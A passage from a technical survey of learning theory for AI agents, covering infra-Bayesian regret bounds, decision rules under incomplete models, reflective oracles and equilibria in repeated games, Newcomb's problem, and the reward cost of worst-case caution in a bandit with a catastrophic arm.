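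A doctor who adjusts a patient's drugs every month can use the same approach. Studies might show how the drugs affect two of the patient's symptoms, except for a few numbers that vary between patients, while a third symptom is too poorly understood to model. The doctor can learn those numbers and plan for the worst case for the third symptom.

Kosoy shows that regret is logarithmic in the number of rounds, T, if there is a gap, suitably defined, between the best option and the rest. This result includes repeated zero-sum games in which the agent has to learn the payoffs. A standard adversarial method guarantees only √T regret for these games. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14, while √T is 1,000.

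Appel and Kosoy improved on the general bound in the case of linear constraints. For a model specified by Z numbers, their bound on regret grows in proportion to Z instead of Z². The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or observations, but it includes two other factors that depend on the geometry of the constraints and can be large.

They also treat robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The total regret over T episodes is at most of order

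H · √(S³AT)

up to logarithms, if the reward still to come in an episode satisfies a suitable limit. The previous best bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew like T^(2/3). It didn't assume this limit, which accounts for an additional factor of H. With that factor removed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes the smaller of the two after about S⁷A episodes. For ten states and five actions, that is 50 million.

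The proof also shows that an agent needs to know little to achieve low regret. For each state and step, Appel and Kosoy replace the full model with a simpler one that constrains the outcome of only one action, the recommended one. For that action, the expected sum of the next reward and a score for the next state must be at least some constant. If the full model is true, so is its replacement, and an agent with low regret against the replacement also has low regret against the full model.

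These are bounds on how much experience an agent needs, but the algorithm that achieves them isn't computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in these decision processes. One exists for the closely related case of two-player games, but it has to observe the opponent's actions, and an agent such as a household robot can't observe everything that influences the people around it. Kosoy and Pathak's later hardness results for small extensions of linear bandits suggest that efficient algorithms will be available only in special cases.

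### What low regret still allows

An agent can have low regret and still behave foolishly in some environments. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 whenever it takes the wrong one of two actions, and loses another 1 whenever it observes a 1 instead of a 0. Its actions don't affect the observations, so it should never take the wrong action. Matolcsi considers a policy that takes the wrong action while the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the right action once they stop alternating.

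If a classical agent's list contains only bandits, this policy has almost no regret. Observations from a fair coin, for example, break the pattern after about two steps. But in an environment that alternates forever, which isn't on the list, the policy loses 0.1 at every step. Adding more environments to the list can rule out this flaw, but a policy can have a similar flaw for any sequence that is still missing. One candidate is the sequence with a 1 at each position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1), which no environment with finitely many states produces.

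Incomplete models provide some protection even against sequences that none of them describes fully. Suppose the agent's list includes a model whose only constraint is that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0, which is true of the square-free sequence. Under this model, an adversary could make all the remaining observations 1, for a loss of about 0.67 per step. It could also produce the square-free sequence and trigger the flaw. About 61% of the observations would then be 1s, and the wrong action would add 0.1, for a total loss of about 0.71 per step. The flaw raises the agent's worst-case loss, so an agent with low regret against this model can't have it.

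The protection disappears if the agent's models are much more pessimistic than the world. Without that model, an adversary who controls the observations well enough to produce the square-free sequence could also make every observation a 1. The agent would then lose 1 per step, which is worse than the flaw, so the flaw doesn't affect the guarantee.

Matolcsi illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its models accounts for so much good luck. The agent is now doing better than its models guarantee, so it could touch the stove again and still reach its target.

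One proposed remedy adds models in which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most a certain amount. Matolcsi doubts that this works, because the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will violate every such model. If the period is the agent's whole life, the model has to refer to γ, and the class may no longer be learnable. For example, a model that refers to γ could have the stove stop burning and start making gold once the agent has touched it for half of its expected lifetime. To test this, the agent has to spend half its life burning its hand, however patient it is.

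A commenter replied that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible model made that worthwhile. But with a rich enough prior, there may always be some model in which touching the stove does some good. The commenter also proposed a stronger requirement, that the agent should converge to a policy that is best for the true model even when small random errors occur, but withdrew it because several models can be true at once without sharing a best policy.

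Choosing the best policy for a given prior doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a coded message keeps appearing in the agent's observations, with a promise of great rewards if, until a certain date, the agent keeps taking an action that slightly lowers its reward. The agent obeys, nothing happens, and a new message gives a later date. If the prior contains many models in which such promises are true and almost none in which they are false, the agent can waste much of its life this way, even though none of these models contains a trap. Matolcsi finds that Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents are both vulnerable, though the prior in his example is contrived. He concludes that the guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments are still weak, but better than those of classical learning theory.

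### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn at all. She considers rules that judge a policy by short records of experience. Each record covers the k steps after a step chosen at random, with probabilities that follow the discount weights. Under an incomplete model, each policy leads to a credal set Θ of distributions over these records. A decision rule D assigns a number to every such set, and this number must change continuously with the set. The agent chooses the policy with the highest number.

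For maximin, D(Θ) is the lowest expected reward in Θ. As an analogue of regret, take the difference between the highest number any policy can get and the number the agent's policy gets. A class is learnable under D if this difference goes to zero for every model as γ approaches 1. Kosoy's test is whether natural classes, such as communicating models with finitely many states, are learnable under a given rule. She reports these results:

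| Rule | Are natural classes learnable? |
|---|---|
| The lowest expected reward (maximin) | Yes |
| A fixed weighted average of the lowest and the highest expected reward | Yes |
| Any rule that never gives a larger set a lower number | Apparently yes |
| The sum of the lowest expected values of two different rewards | Not in general |
| Maximin plus a rule that never gives a larger set a lower number | Not in general |

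Rules of the third kind are of little interest because they assume that everything the model leaves open will turn out in the agent's favor. Rules of the fourth kind seem more reasonable, but Kosoy's result means that an agent using one may be unable to learn. An example is an agent that wants food and safety and adds its worst case for food to its worst case for safety, even if no single environment is bad for both.

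Whether any other continuous rules pass the test is an open problem. If none do, requiring learnability would leave very few alternatives to maximin. This would be a new kind of argument for maximin, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include a dislike of uncertainty but nothing about learning. The test doesn't cover minimax regret, however, because regret depends on what other policies would have earned in the same environment, and the set Θ for one policy doesn't contain that information.

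### Do Bayes-Savage agents learn?

Kosoy proposed proving that Bayes-Savage agents converge as a research goal, and nobody seems to have published a proof since. Her later bounds, including those with Appel, all use the maximin benchmark.

A limited guarantee is easy to derive if some policy comes within δ of the best possible value in every environment of every model on the list. A Bayes-Savage agent minimises its largest regret over all mixtures of these environments, so its largest regret is also at most δ. If the true environment belongs to a model with weight w, the agent therefore comes within 2δ/w of the best value there. The agent learns if δ goes to zero as it becomes more patient.

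Incomplete models usually violate this assumption. In the example of the two bakeries, the newcomer can guarantee bread only half the time, while somebody who knows the owners' whole schedule gets it every day. This is not a problem for the maximin benchmark, which requires only the best guarantee. It is unknown whether a Bayes-Savage agent still learns everything that can be learned in such cases.

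### Caution that depends on the evidence

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an agent uses ordinary probabilistic models but suspects that they are all wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, asks for a decision rule with two properties. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee whatever the outcomes, minus a small margin. A rule is consistent if the agent does nearly as well as the best action whenever one of its models is close enough to the truth.

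Maximising expected utility isn't safe. In Lanzani's example, an agent can bet on heads or tails at even odds, or stay out. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, in which the chance of heads is 90% or 40%. The 40% model fits the evidence better, so the agent ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average, when it could have had 0 by staying out. Always choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff across the models isn't a full solution either, because that rule isn't consistent.

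Lanzani's agent updates its weights w(q) on the models by Bayes' rule, and values an action a at

Σ_q w(q) · min_p ( E_p[u(a, y)] + R(p‖q)/λ )

where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the outcome is y. This resembles the earlier rule between expected utility and maximin, in which an imagined opponent pays for changes by their relative entropy R. Here the opponent changes each model q into some p, instead of changing the prior. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious, and λ itself depends on the evidence. The agent compares how well its best model fits the data with how well the best distribution from a much wider set fits them. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, and divides by the number of rounds and by a constant c.

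In the coin example, the average log-likelihood ratio settles at about 0.08. The agent stops betting on tails if λ is above about 0.41, so any c below 0.2 keeps it from betting. If one of its models were correct, λ would fall to zero and the agent would end up maximising expected utility.

Lanzani proves that for some value of c this rule is both safe and consistent. He also shows that in some problems, every rule whose caution grows or shrinks at a different rate lacks one of the two properties. But the right c depends on the problem, and the theorem has strong assumptions. Each action's true probabilities must stay fixed, and the same model must fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes bandits. Safety is also a weaker requirement than Kosoy's, because its benchmark assumes the worst outcome in every round and leaves out any constraint the agent has learned.

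### The guarantees side by side

For AIXI and other Bayesian agents, "true" in the table means that the exact environment is on the list, while for the other agents a true constraint is enough. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has its own row because it uses the infra-Bayesian benchmark without maximising a weighted guarantee.

| Agent | Assumption | Benchmark | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | True environment on its list | What its own policy earns | Finite total prediction error | Proved |
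| AIXI | True environment on its list | Best policy for that environment | None | Fails because of traps and too little exploration |
| Bayesian agent with a learnable class | True environment in the class | Best policy for that environment | Weighted average shortfall of any learning policy, divided by the environment's weight | Proved |
| Infra-Bayesian agent with a learnable class | A true model in the class | Best guarantee under that model | Weighted average regret of any learning policy, divided by the model's weight | Proved |
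| Infra-Bayesian agent with the universal incomplete prior | A true model in the prior | Best guarantee under that model | None | Impossible for all models at once, because of traps |
| Appel and Kosoy's algorithm | A true model in the class, and repeated rounds | Best guarantee under that model | Total regret of order √T for linear constraints and for robust Markov decision processes, up to logarithms | Proved, but not computationally efficient |
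| Bayes-Savage agent with a class where one policy does nearly as well as possible in every environment | A true model in the class | Best policy for the true environment | At most 2δ/w | Follows from the short argument above |
| Bayes-Savage agent with incomplete models in general | A true model in the prior | Not settled | None | Research aim, with no known proof |

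## What happens when such agents face each other or a predictor?

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the sides match, and player 2 gets it if they differ. For player 1, the environment is the game together with player 2's policy. AIXI's list of environments includes none that contain a second AIXI, so the prediction theorem doesn't apply when both players are AIXI agents. Nothing then guarantees that either player learns what the other will do.

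### What a grain of truth would achieve

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat one game forever and see each other's actions. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others', and maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs about the others' policies. If these beliefs give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow (a "grain of truth"), the players eventually predict each other accurately. Their play also comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

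Accurate prediction follows from the same inequality as AIXI's prediction theorem, and a player that maximises against accurate predictions plays close to a best reply. It may still be wrong about what would follow an action it never takes. For example, it may keep cooperating because it wrongly expects retaliation. Its play is then the same as in an equilibrium where the other player would retaliate, so the equilibrium theorem describes the course of play and not the players' full policies. A grain of truth is sufficient for this result but not necessary. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) gives conditions that are both.

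Beliefs with a grain of truth are hard to find because the players need a class of policies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of the policies never defects first. Against such opponents, cooperating after a defection gains nothing, so a player only has to decide when to defect first. The player's best reply is therefore also in the class, whatever weights the player gives to the opponent's possible policies.

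This stops working if the class also includes tit for tat, a policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, because the best reply may then lie outside the class. The class of all computable policies has the same problem because the best reply to a mixture of them can be uncomputable. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each policy a positive probability.

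### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's solution gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an idea from 2015. A reflective oracle's answers must be correct, whereas Kosoy's oracle is a table with arbitrary entries. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. The program may itself query the oracle.

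The definition avoids a paradox by letting the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly the threshold p. Consider a program that queries whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer is always "yes", the program always outputs 0, and if the answer is always "no", it always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle instead answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. A fixed-point theorem shows that consistent answers exist for all queries at once.

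If a program may run forever without an output, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way. By trying different values of p, an agent can narrow down a proper probability for every program's output. Every program therefore defines an environment without missing probability, and an algorithm can list all these environments.

The oracle also helps an agent choose. Suppose one action is worth 0.7 and another 0.5. The agent picks a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6, asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is "yes". If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly one half and the answer may be random, which is fine because either action is as good as the other. Exact AIXI is so hard to compute because of ties like this.

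With the oracle, a program can compute both a Bayesian mixture over the whole class and the best policy for that mixture. The class therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind, which solves the grain of truth problem.

Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all the queries. At stage k it gives each of the first k queries a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k), and checks these values by running the programs for k steps. If the values are consistent so far, it extends them to the next query. Otherwise it goes back and tries other values. Each stage has only finitely many values to try, so every answer eventually settles, but there is no way to tell when it has.

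### Which agents reach an equilibrium?

The results depend on what the agents know at the start:

| What the agents know | How they choose | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's policies | Best reply | There are policies that form an exact Nash equilibrium, even after histories that never occur |
| The game, which repeats | Best policy under a Bayesian mixture | Play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
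| Neither | Best policy under a Bayesian mixture | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | The chance that each agent is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 |

The result for a known game was claimed in 2016 without a full proof. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) supplied the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and showed that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, if the players care little about the future, each ends up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. The randomness comes from how the oracle resolves ties.

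If the players don't know the game, dogmatic priors can keep them from learning it. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 2 wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under its prior, any change would almost certainly lead to zero reward forever, so it never changes its play.

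Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this, but the resulting equilibrium can still be poor. Leike notes in his thesis that two Thompson samplers need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Agents that have all fallen into a trap also count as in equilibrium, just as a single agent in a trap counts as optimal.

These results seem to conflict with older impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can satisfy four conditions together:

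- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a policy after simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.

The reflective class lacks the last property. At step t, a policy can query which action the t-th program on the list is more likely to take, and then take the other one. Every deterministic program on the list must therefore disagree with this policy at least once.

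Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, add a small random amount to each payoff. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players stop randomising. In matching pennies, a player that doesn't randomise loses unless its opponent fails to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle can divide missing probability in a way that makes the values of two actions exactly equal. The reply removes the contradiction with Foster and Young's result, but it also shows how much the equilibrium depends on the oracle's details.

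### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also use the oracle to predict its own behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues apply the oracle to an agent that doesn't plan ahead, but predicts its later actions as it would predict another agent's and takes the next action that is best given those predictions. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Nobody has yet fully proved that such an agent comes to act as well as one that plans.

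Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by letting the agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so its own choices can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma above against a copy of itself, and assigns probability q to the copy making the same choice. The expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 4(1 − q) for defecting, so the agent cooperates if q is above 2/3. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does.

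Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes favours the belief that agents' choices are correlated, because two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated ones. They prove that, if their agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach a new kind of equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly a best reply under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. This makes cooperation possible where a Nash equilibrium would rule it out. But an agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take may remain wrong, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

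### Kosoy's objections to reflective oracles

Kosoy agrees that reflective oracles show the grain of truth problem can be solved. She proposed incomplete models as an alternative because she had three objections to the oracles.

There are many reflective oracles, and the convergence results assume that all agents use the same one. Consider a coordination game in which two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. One oracle can lead players who know each other's programs to choose A, and another can lead the same programs to choose B. If the players use different oracles, one may choose A and the other B, and both get nothing. Kosoy complains that the oracle selects an equilibrium in advance for every game, while real agents would have to reach one by something like negotiation.

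Later work supports this objection. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, so the oracles differ widely. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players share one, though they suggest this may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues also rely on reflective oracles for their grain of truth.

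Kosoy also wants good play against other agents to follow from a general ability to handle environments too complex to simulate. She doubts that reflective oracles would help with realistic environments that contain no other agents. They can help an agent predict itself, which involves the same circularity even when the agent is alone, but that is still a problem about agents. To predict a storm or the spread of a disease, an agent with a reflective oracle needs a complete description of the process among its hypotheses, just as AIXI does.

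Finally, reflective oracles are uncomputable. The 2016 algorithm can approximate one to any desired accuracy, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Kosoy considers uncomputability the least serious of her objections, and it applies to her own proposal too.

### Opponents that may do anything

An incomplete model can avoid the circularity by leaving out how the opponent decides. In matching pennies, such a model might contain only the rules of the game. A maximin agent then tosses a fair coin each round, which gives it an average reward of one half against any opponent that can't foresee the toss, including AIXI or a copy of itself.

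John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this approach works for every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a value v. One player can guarantee an average of at least v, and the other can prevent it from getting more. If both use maximin, they are in a Nash equilibrium from the first round, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own policy. This doesn't require a shared oracle or a grain of truth about each other. If they don't know the payoffs in advance, they can learn them with logarithmic regret, as Kosoy proved for repeated zero-sum games.

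The same caution keeps the agent from exploiting a weak opponent. If the opponent always shows heads, player 1 still tosses a coin and wins only half the rounds. To do better, it needs a more informative model on its list, such as one in which the opponent shows heads at least 90% of the time. Under that model, it can guarantee winning 90% of the rounds on average.

### When both players want the same thing

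In the coordination game, the players' interests do not conflict. Suppose an agent knows the payoffs but nothing about the other player, and chooses A with probability q. Its expected payoff is 2q if the other player chooses A and 1 − q if the other chooses B. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/3. A maximin agent therefore chooses A with probability 1/3, even though A is the better option for both players.

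The best reply to A earns 2 and the best reply to B earns 1, so the agent's regret is 2(1 − q) if the other player chooses A and q if the other player chooses B. Minimax regret selects q = 2/3, where the two regrets are equal.

| | Chance of A | Guarantee | Largest regret | Average reward if both players use the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

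Two maximin agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Each chooses A with probability 1/3, which makes A and B both worth 2/3 to the other player, so neither can gain by changing. This is the worst of the game's three equilibria. Two minimax regret agents earn more, but they are not in equilibrium. Each chooses A with probability 2/3, which makes A worth 4/3 to the other player and B only 1/3, so each could earn more by always choosing A.

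Maximin does not lead to equilibria in general. In a variant of the game, player 1 still gets 2 for A and 1 for B when the choices match, but player 2 gets 1 for A and 2 for B. Under maximin, player 1 chooses A with probability 1/3 and player 2 chooses A with probability 2/3. This is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would do better by always choosing B. Under minimax regret, player 1 chooses A with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3, which is the equilibrium in which both players randomise.

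This is because both rules use only the agent's own payoffs when the model allows the opponent to do anything. In an equilibrium where both players randomise, each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent, so those probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. A Bayes-Savage agent plays an equilibrium strategy against an imagined opponent, Metanoia, who aims to maximise the agent's regret, but the real player may have a different aim. Minimax regret in a single round therefore doesn't explain why agents would reach a Nash equilibrium.

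### What might repeated play add?

More informative models can lead the players to a better outcome. Suppose a maximin agent in the coordination game gives weight w to a model in which the other player chooses A at least 90% of the time, and the remaining weight to a model that allows any behavior. If the agent raises its own probability of choosing A by 0.1 from q = 1/3, its guarantee rises by 0.17 under the informative model and falls by 0.1 under the other model. If w is above about 0.37, the agent always chooses A. Two such agents get 2 each, and each agent's behavior is consistent with the other's informative model.

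If one agent instead gives a weight of 0.8 to a model in which the other player chooses B at least 90% of the time, it always chooses B and gets nothing against an agent that expects A. The prior selects the equilibrium, much as the oracle does for reflective agents. Over many rounds, both agents' informative models would fail, but whether the agents would then settle on the same choice depends on the other models on their lists.

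Kosoy hopes that agents can achieve through learning what they don't achieve in a single round. The guarantees for learnable classes hold for each agent separately, however complicated the other player is. In repeated zero-sum games, these guarantees are enough to secure the value of the game.

Other games need more, because each agent has to satisfy informative models on the other's list while both are still changing their behaviour. Kosoy expected, but did not prove, that agents would converge to policies that survive when players repeatedly discard any policy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. She also expected, again without proof, that they would converge to a Nash equilibrium under further assumptions, such as sufficient patience.

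One approach Kosoy suggested uses models of the form "if you follow policy π, your reward will be at least r". An agent with many such models would eventually do at least as well as the simple policies they describe. This isn't quite a Nash equilibrium, because a more complicated policy might do better. She thought that in simple games the agents might end up acting as if they drew their actions at random from an equilibrium, but this is also unproved. Leike and colleagues' convergence theorem covers far more games than anything proved for agents with incomplete models, but it requires a shared oracle.

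### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

A predictor can respond to an agent's policy before the agent has acted. The definition of an environment doesn't allow this, because it makes the probability of a percept depend only on the history so far. Aryal and colleagues call an environment policy-dependent if its behaviour depends on the policy itself. In one of their examples, other drivers have come to expect an autonomous car's driving style.

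One test of the infra-Bayesian agent used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. The agent sees a transparent box containing 1 dollar and an opaque box containing either 10 dollars or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the 10 dollars in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise.

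| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is to one-box with some probability p. A predictor with accuracy a, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

(2a − 1)p + (1 − a)

At a = 1 this is p, and at a = 0.5 it is one half whatever the policy. The agent gets 10 dollars whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus 1 dollar whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

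10 · [(2a − 1)p + (1 − a)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10a + (20a − 11)p

The average payoff rises with p if 20a is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy is above 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5 on average. The threshold depends on the amounts in the boxes. In the original puzzle, they hold a thousand and a million dollars, and one-boxing is best above an accuracy of 0.5005.

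In the experiment, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, recommends two-boxing because the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the contents, recommends one-boxing. Aryal and colleagues argue that evidential decision theory reaches this answer without modelling the causes correctly and can go wrong in similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential reasoning for agents that are part of the world they predict.

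The experiment tests planning, not learning. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn. The worst case played no part either, because the agent knew the accuracy exactly. An agent that maximised expected reward over policies with the same formula would have made the same choices. The result depended on the agent comparing policies and not just actions.

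Sets would matter if the agent knew only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing would then guarantee an expected payoff of 5, and two-boxing would guarantee 2. Choosing between them with a fair coin would guarantee 5.5, so a maximin agent would do that. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, its regret is p when the accuracy is 0.5 and 7(1 − p) when it is 0.9. A minimax-regret agent would choose p = 7/8, which makes the two regrets equal and so minimizes the larger one.

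Learning in such environments is harder. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by James Bell and colleagues about agents that learn the value of each action from experience. If such an agent settles on a policy, the policy's actions must look best while the predictor expects that policy, but the agent may never settle. One-boxing fails this condition. If the predictor is 90% accurate and the agent almost always one-boxes, the opaque box is full about 90% of the time, so one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 10. The agent then learns to take both boxes more often, the predictor comes to expect it, and the average reward falls towards 2.

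## What does preparing for the worst case cost?

No opponent can exploit a maximin agent that plays matching pennies by tossing a coin, but the agent wins only half its rounds against someone who always shows heads. It can also do worse than it could when it has no opponent, because it still prepares for bad outcomes that nobody is trying to bring about. Critics of infra-Bayesianism doubt that such preparation makes sense.

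### Why expect the worst?

One critic imagines an agent that understands most of physics but not one kind of particle. A laboratory feeds measurements of the particle into a badly secured computer. In principle the measurements could spell out a program that takes over the machine, so an agent that prepares for the worst might blow up the laboratory. The critic also mentions pseudorandom numbers, which follow a fixed rule but look random to anyone without enough computing power to find it. An agent that can't predict these numbers might treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

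Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each of its weighted models, and one of these can describe fair coin tosses. By definition, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom sequence from coin tosses. An infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power is itself an efficient algorithm, so the coin model fits the sequence as far as it can tell. Kosoy compares maximin to proof in logic. A theorem holds in every world where the axioms are true, and a maximin agent makes every gain it could prove from its model.

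Wyeth raises a more basic doubt in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, where he sees no obvious philosophical reason for pessimism, even under Knightian uncertainty. He does mention a possible technical reason. If a history takes few bits to describe, a short program can behave normally until that history occurs and then always produce the percept that leaves the lowest guaranteed utility. AIXI's mixture gives short programs a high weight, so it already gives the worst continuation a high weight. Under somewhat less natural assumptions, however, another short program produces the best continuation. Wyeth suggests that the mixture may therefore act more like the Hurwicz rule, which takes a fixed weighted average of the worst and best cases. This rule also passes Kosoy's learnability test, so the test gives no reason to prefer pure pessimism.

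A reader of Wyeth's essay partly defends preparing for the worst case. The reader argues that an agent can't steer the parts of the world it doesn't understand, so those parts will turn out about average, which is worse than what the agent achieves where it has control. This is a reason to expect less from the unknown, but an average result may still be much better than the worst one.

Kosoy argues against averaging on computational grounds. A Bayesian agent with limited computing power has to assume that the world is both simple to describe and easy to compute, which she considers false. An infra-Bayesian agent only needs the world to have some properties that are simple to describe and easy to compute. This is a good reason to use incomplete models, but it doesn't settle which decision rule to use with them. The better argument for maximin is still the guarantee it provides, though a maximin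 agent has no special protection against dangers that all its models rule out.

### When the prior decides

Kosoy's reply works only with a suitable prior, as the laboratory example shows. Suppose that leaving the laboratory alone is worth 0.9 if the measurements are harmless and 0 if they contain a hostile program. Destroying it is worth 0.5 in either case. The agent has two models:

| Model | Guarantee if it leaves the laboratory alone | Guarantee if it destroys the laboratory |
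|---|---|---|
| The measurements can be anything | 0 | 0.5 |
| The measurements can't take over the computer | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the reassuring model has weight w, leaving the laboratory alone is worth 0.9w, so the agent leaves it alone only if w is above about 0.56. Unlike a model that allows every environment, the permissive model in the table affects the choice, because its worst case is terrible but the agent can spend resources to prevent it.

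The agent counts the permissive model's whole weight as if disaster were certain under that model. A Bayesian agent would also consider how likely a hostile program is. If it thought the chance was one in a million, it would leave the laboratory alone even with no confidence in the reassuring model.

Later evidence doesn't help in this example, so the initial weights determine whether the agent destroys the laboratory. If it does, it never finds out whether the measurements were harmless. If it leaves the laboratory alone on the first day, a hostile program could have arrived that day, so its plan guarantees 0 under the permissive model. Nothing it does afterwards can change that guarantee, so the model stops affecting its choices.

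### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in a two-armed bandit. At the start of each run, one arm, chosen at random, gets a 0.7 chance of giving a reward of 1 per pull, and the other gets a 0.3 chance. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm has a small chance of giving −1000.

Their reported regrets correspond to a 1% chance of this catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. In a risky world, the arm with the higher usual reward then gives 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the regret. In a safe world, each pull of the other arm adds 0.4.

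All the agents know how the bandit works and start with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. Some of them are greedy and always take the arm with the higher expected reward, while others use Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps "safe" and "risky" as a set without probabilities and takes the arm with the better worst case.

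| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
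| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agents keep pulling the dangerous arm, because a risky world looks almost exactly like a safe one until a catastrophe happens. About a third of the runs end without a catastrophe.

The infra-Bayesian agent's figure of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds means that in a typical run it pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It learns which arm gives higher rewards and then avoids it, because that arm would be the dangerous one in a risky world. The loss continues throughout the run, so the total loss would be about ten times as large in a run ten times as long.

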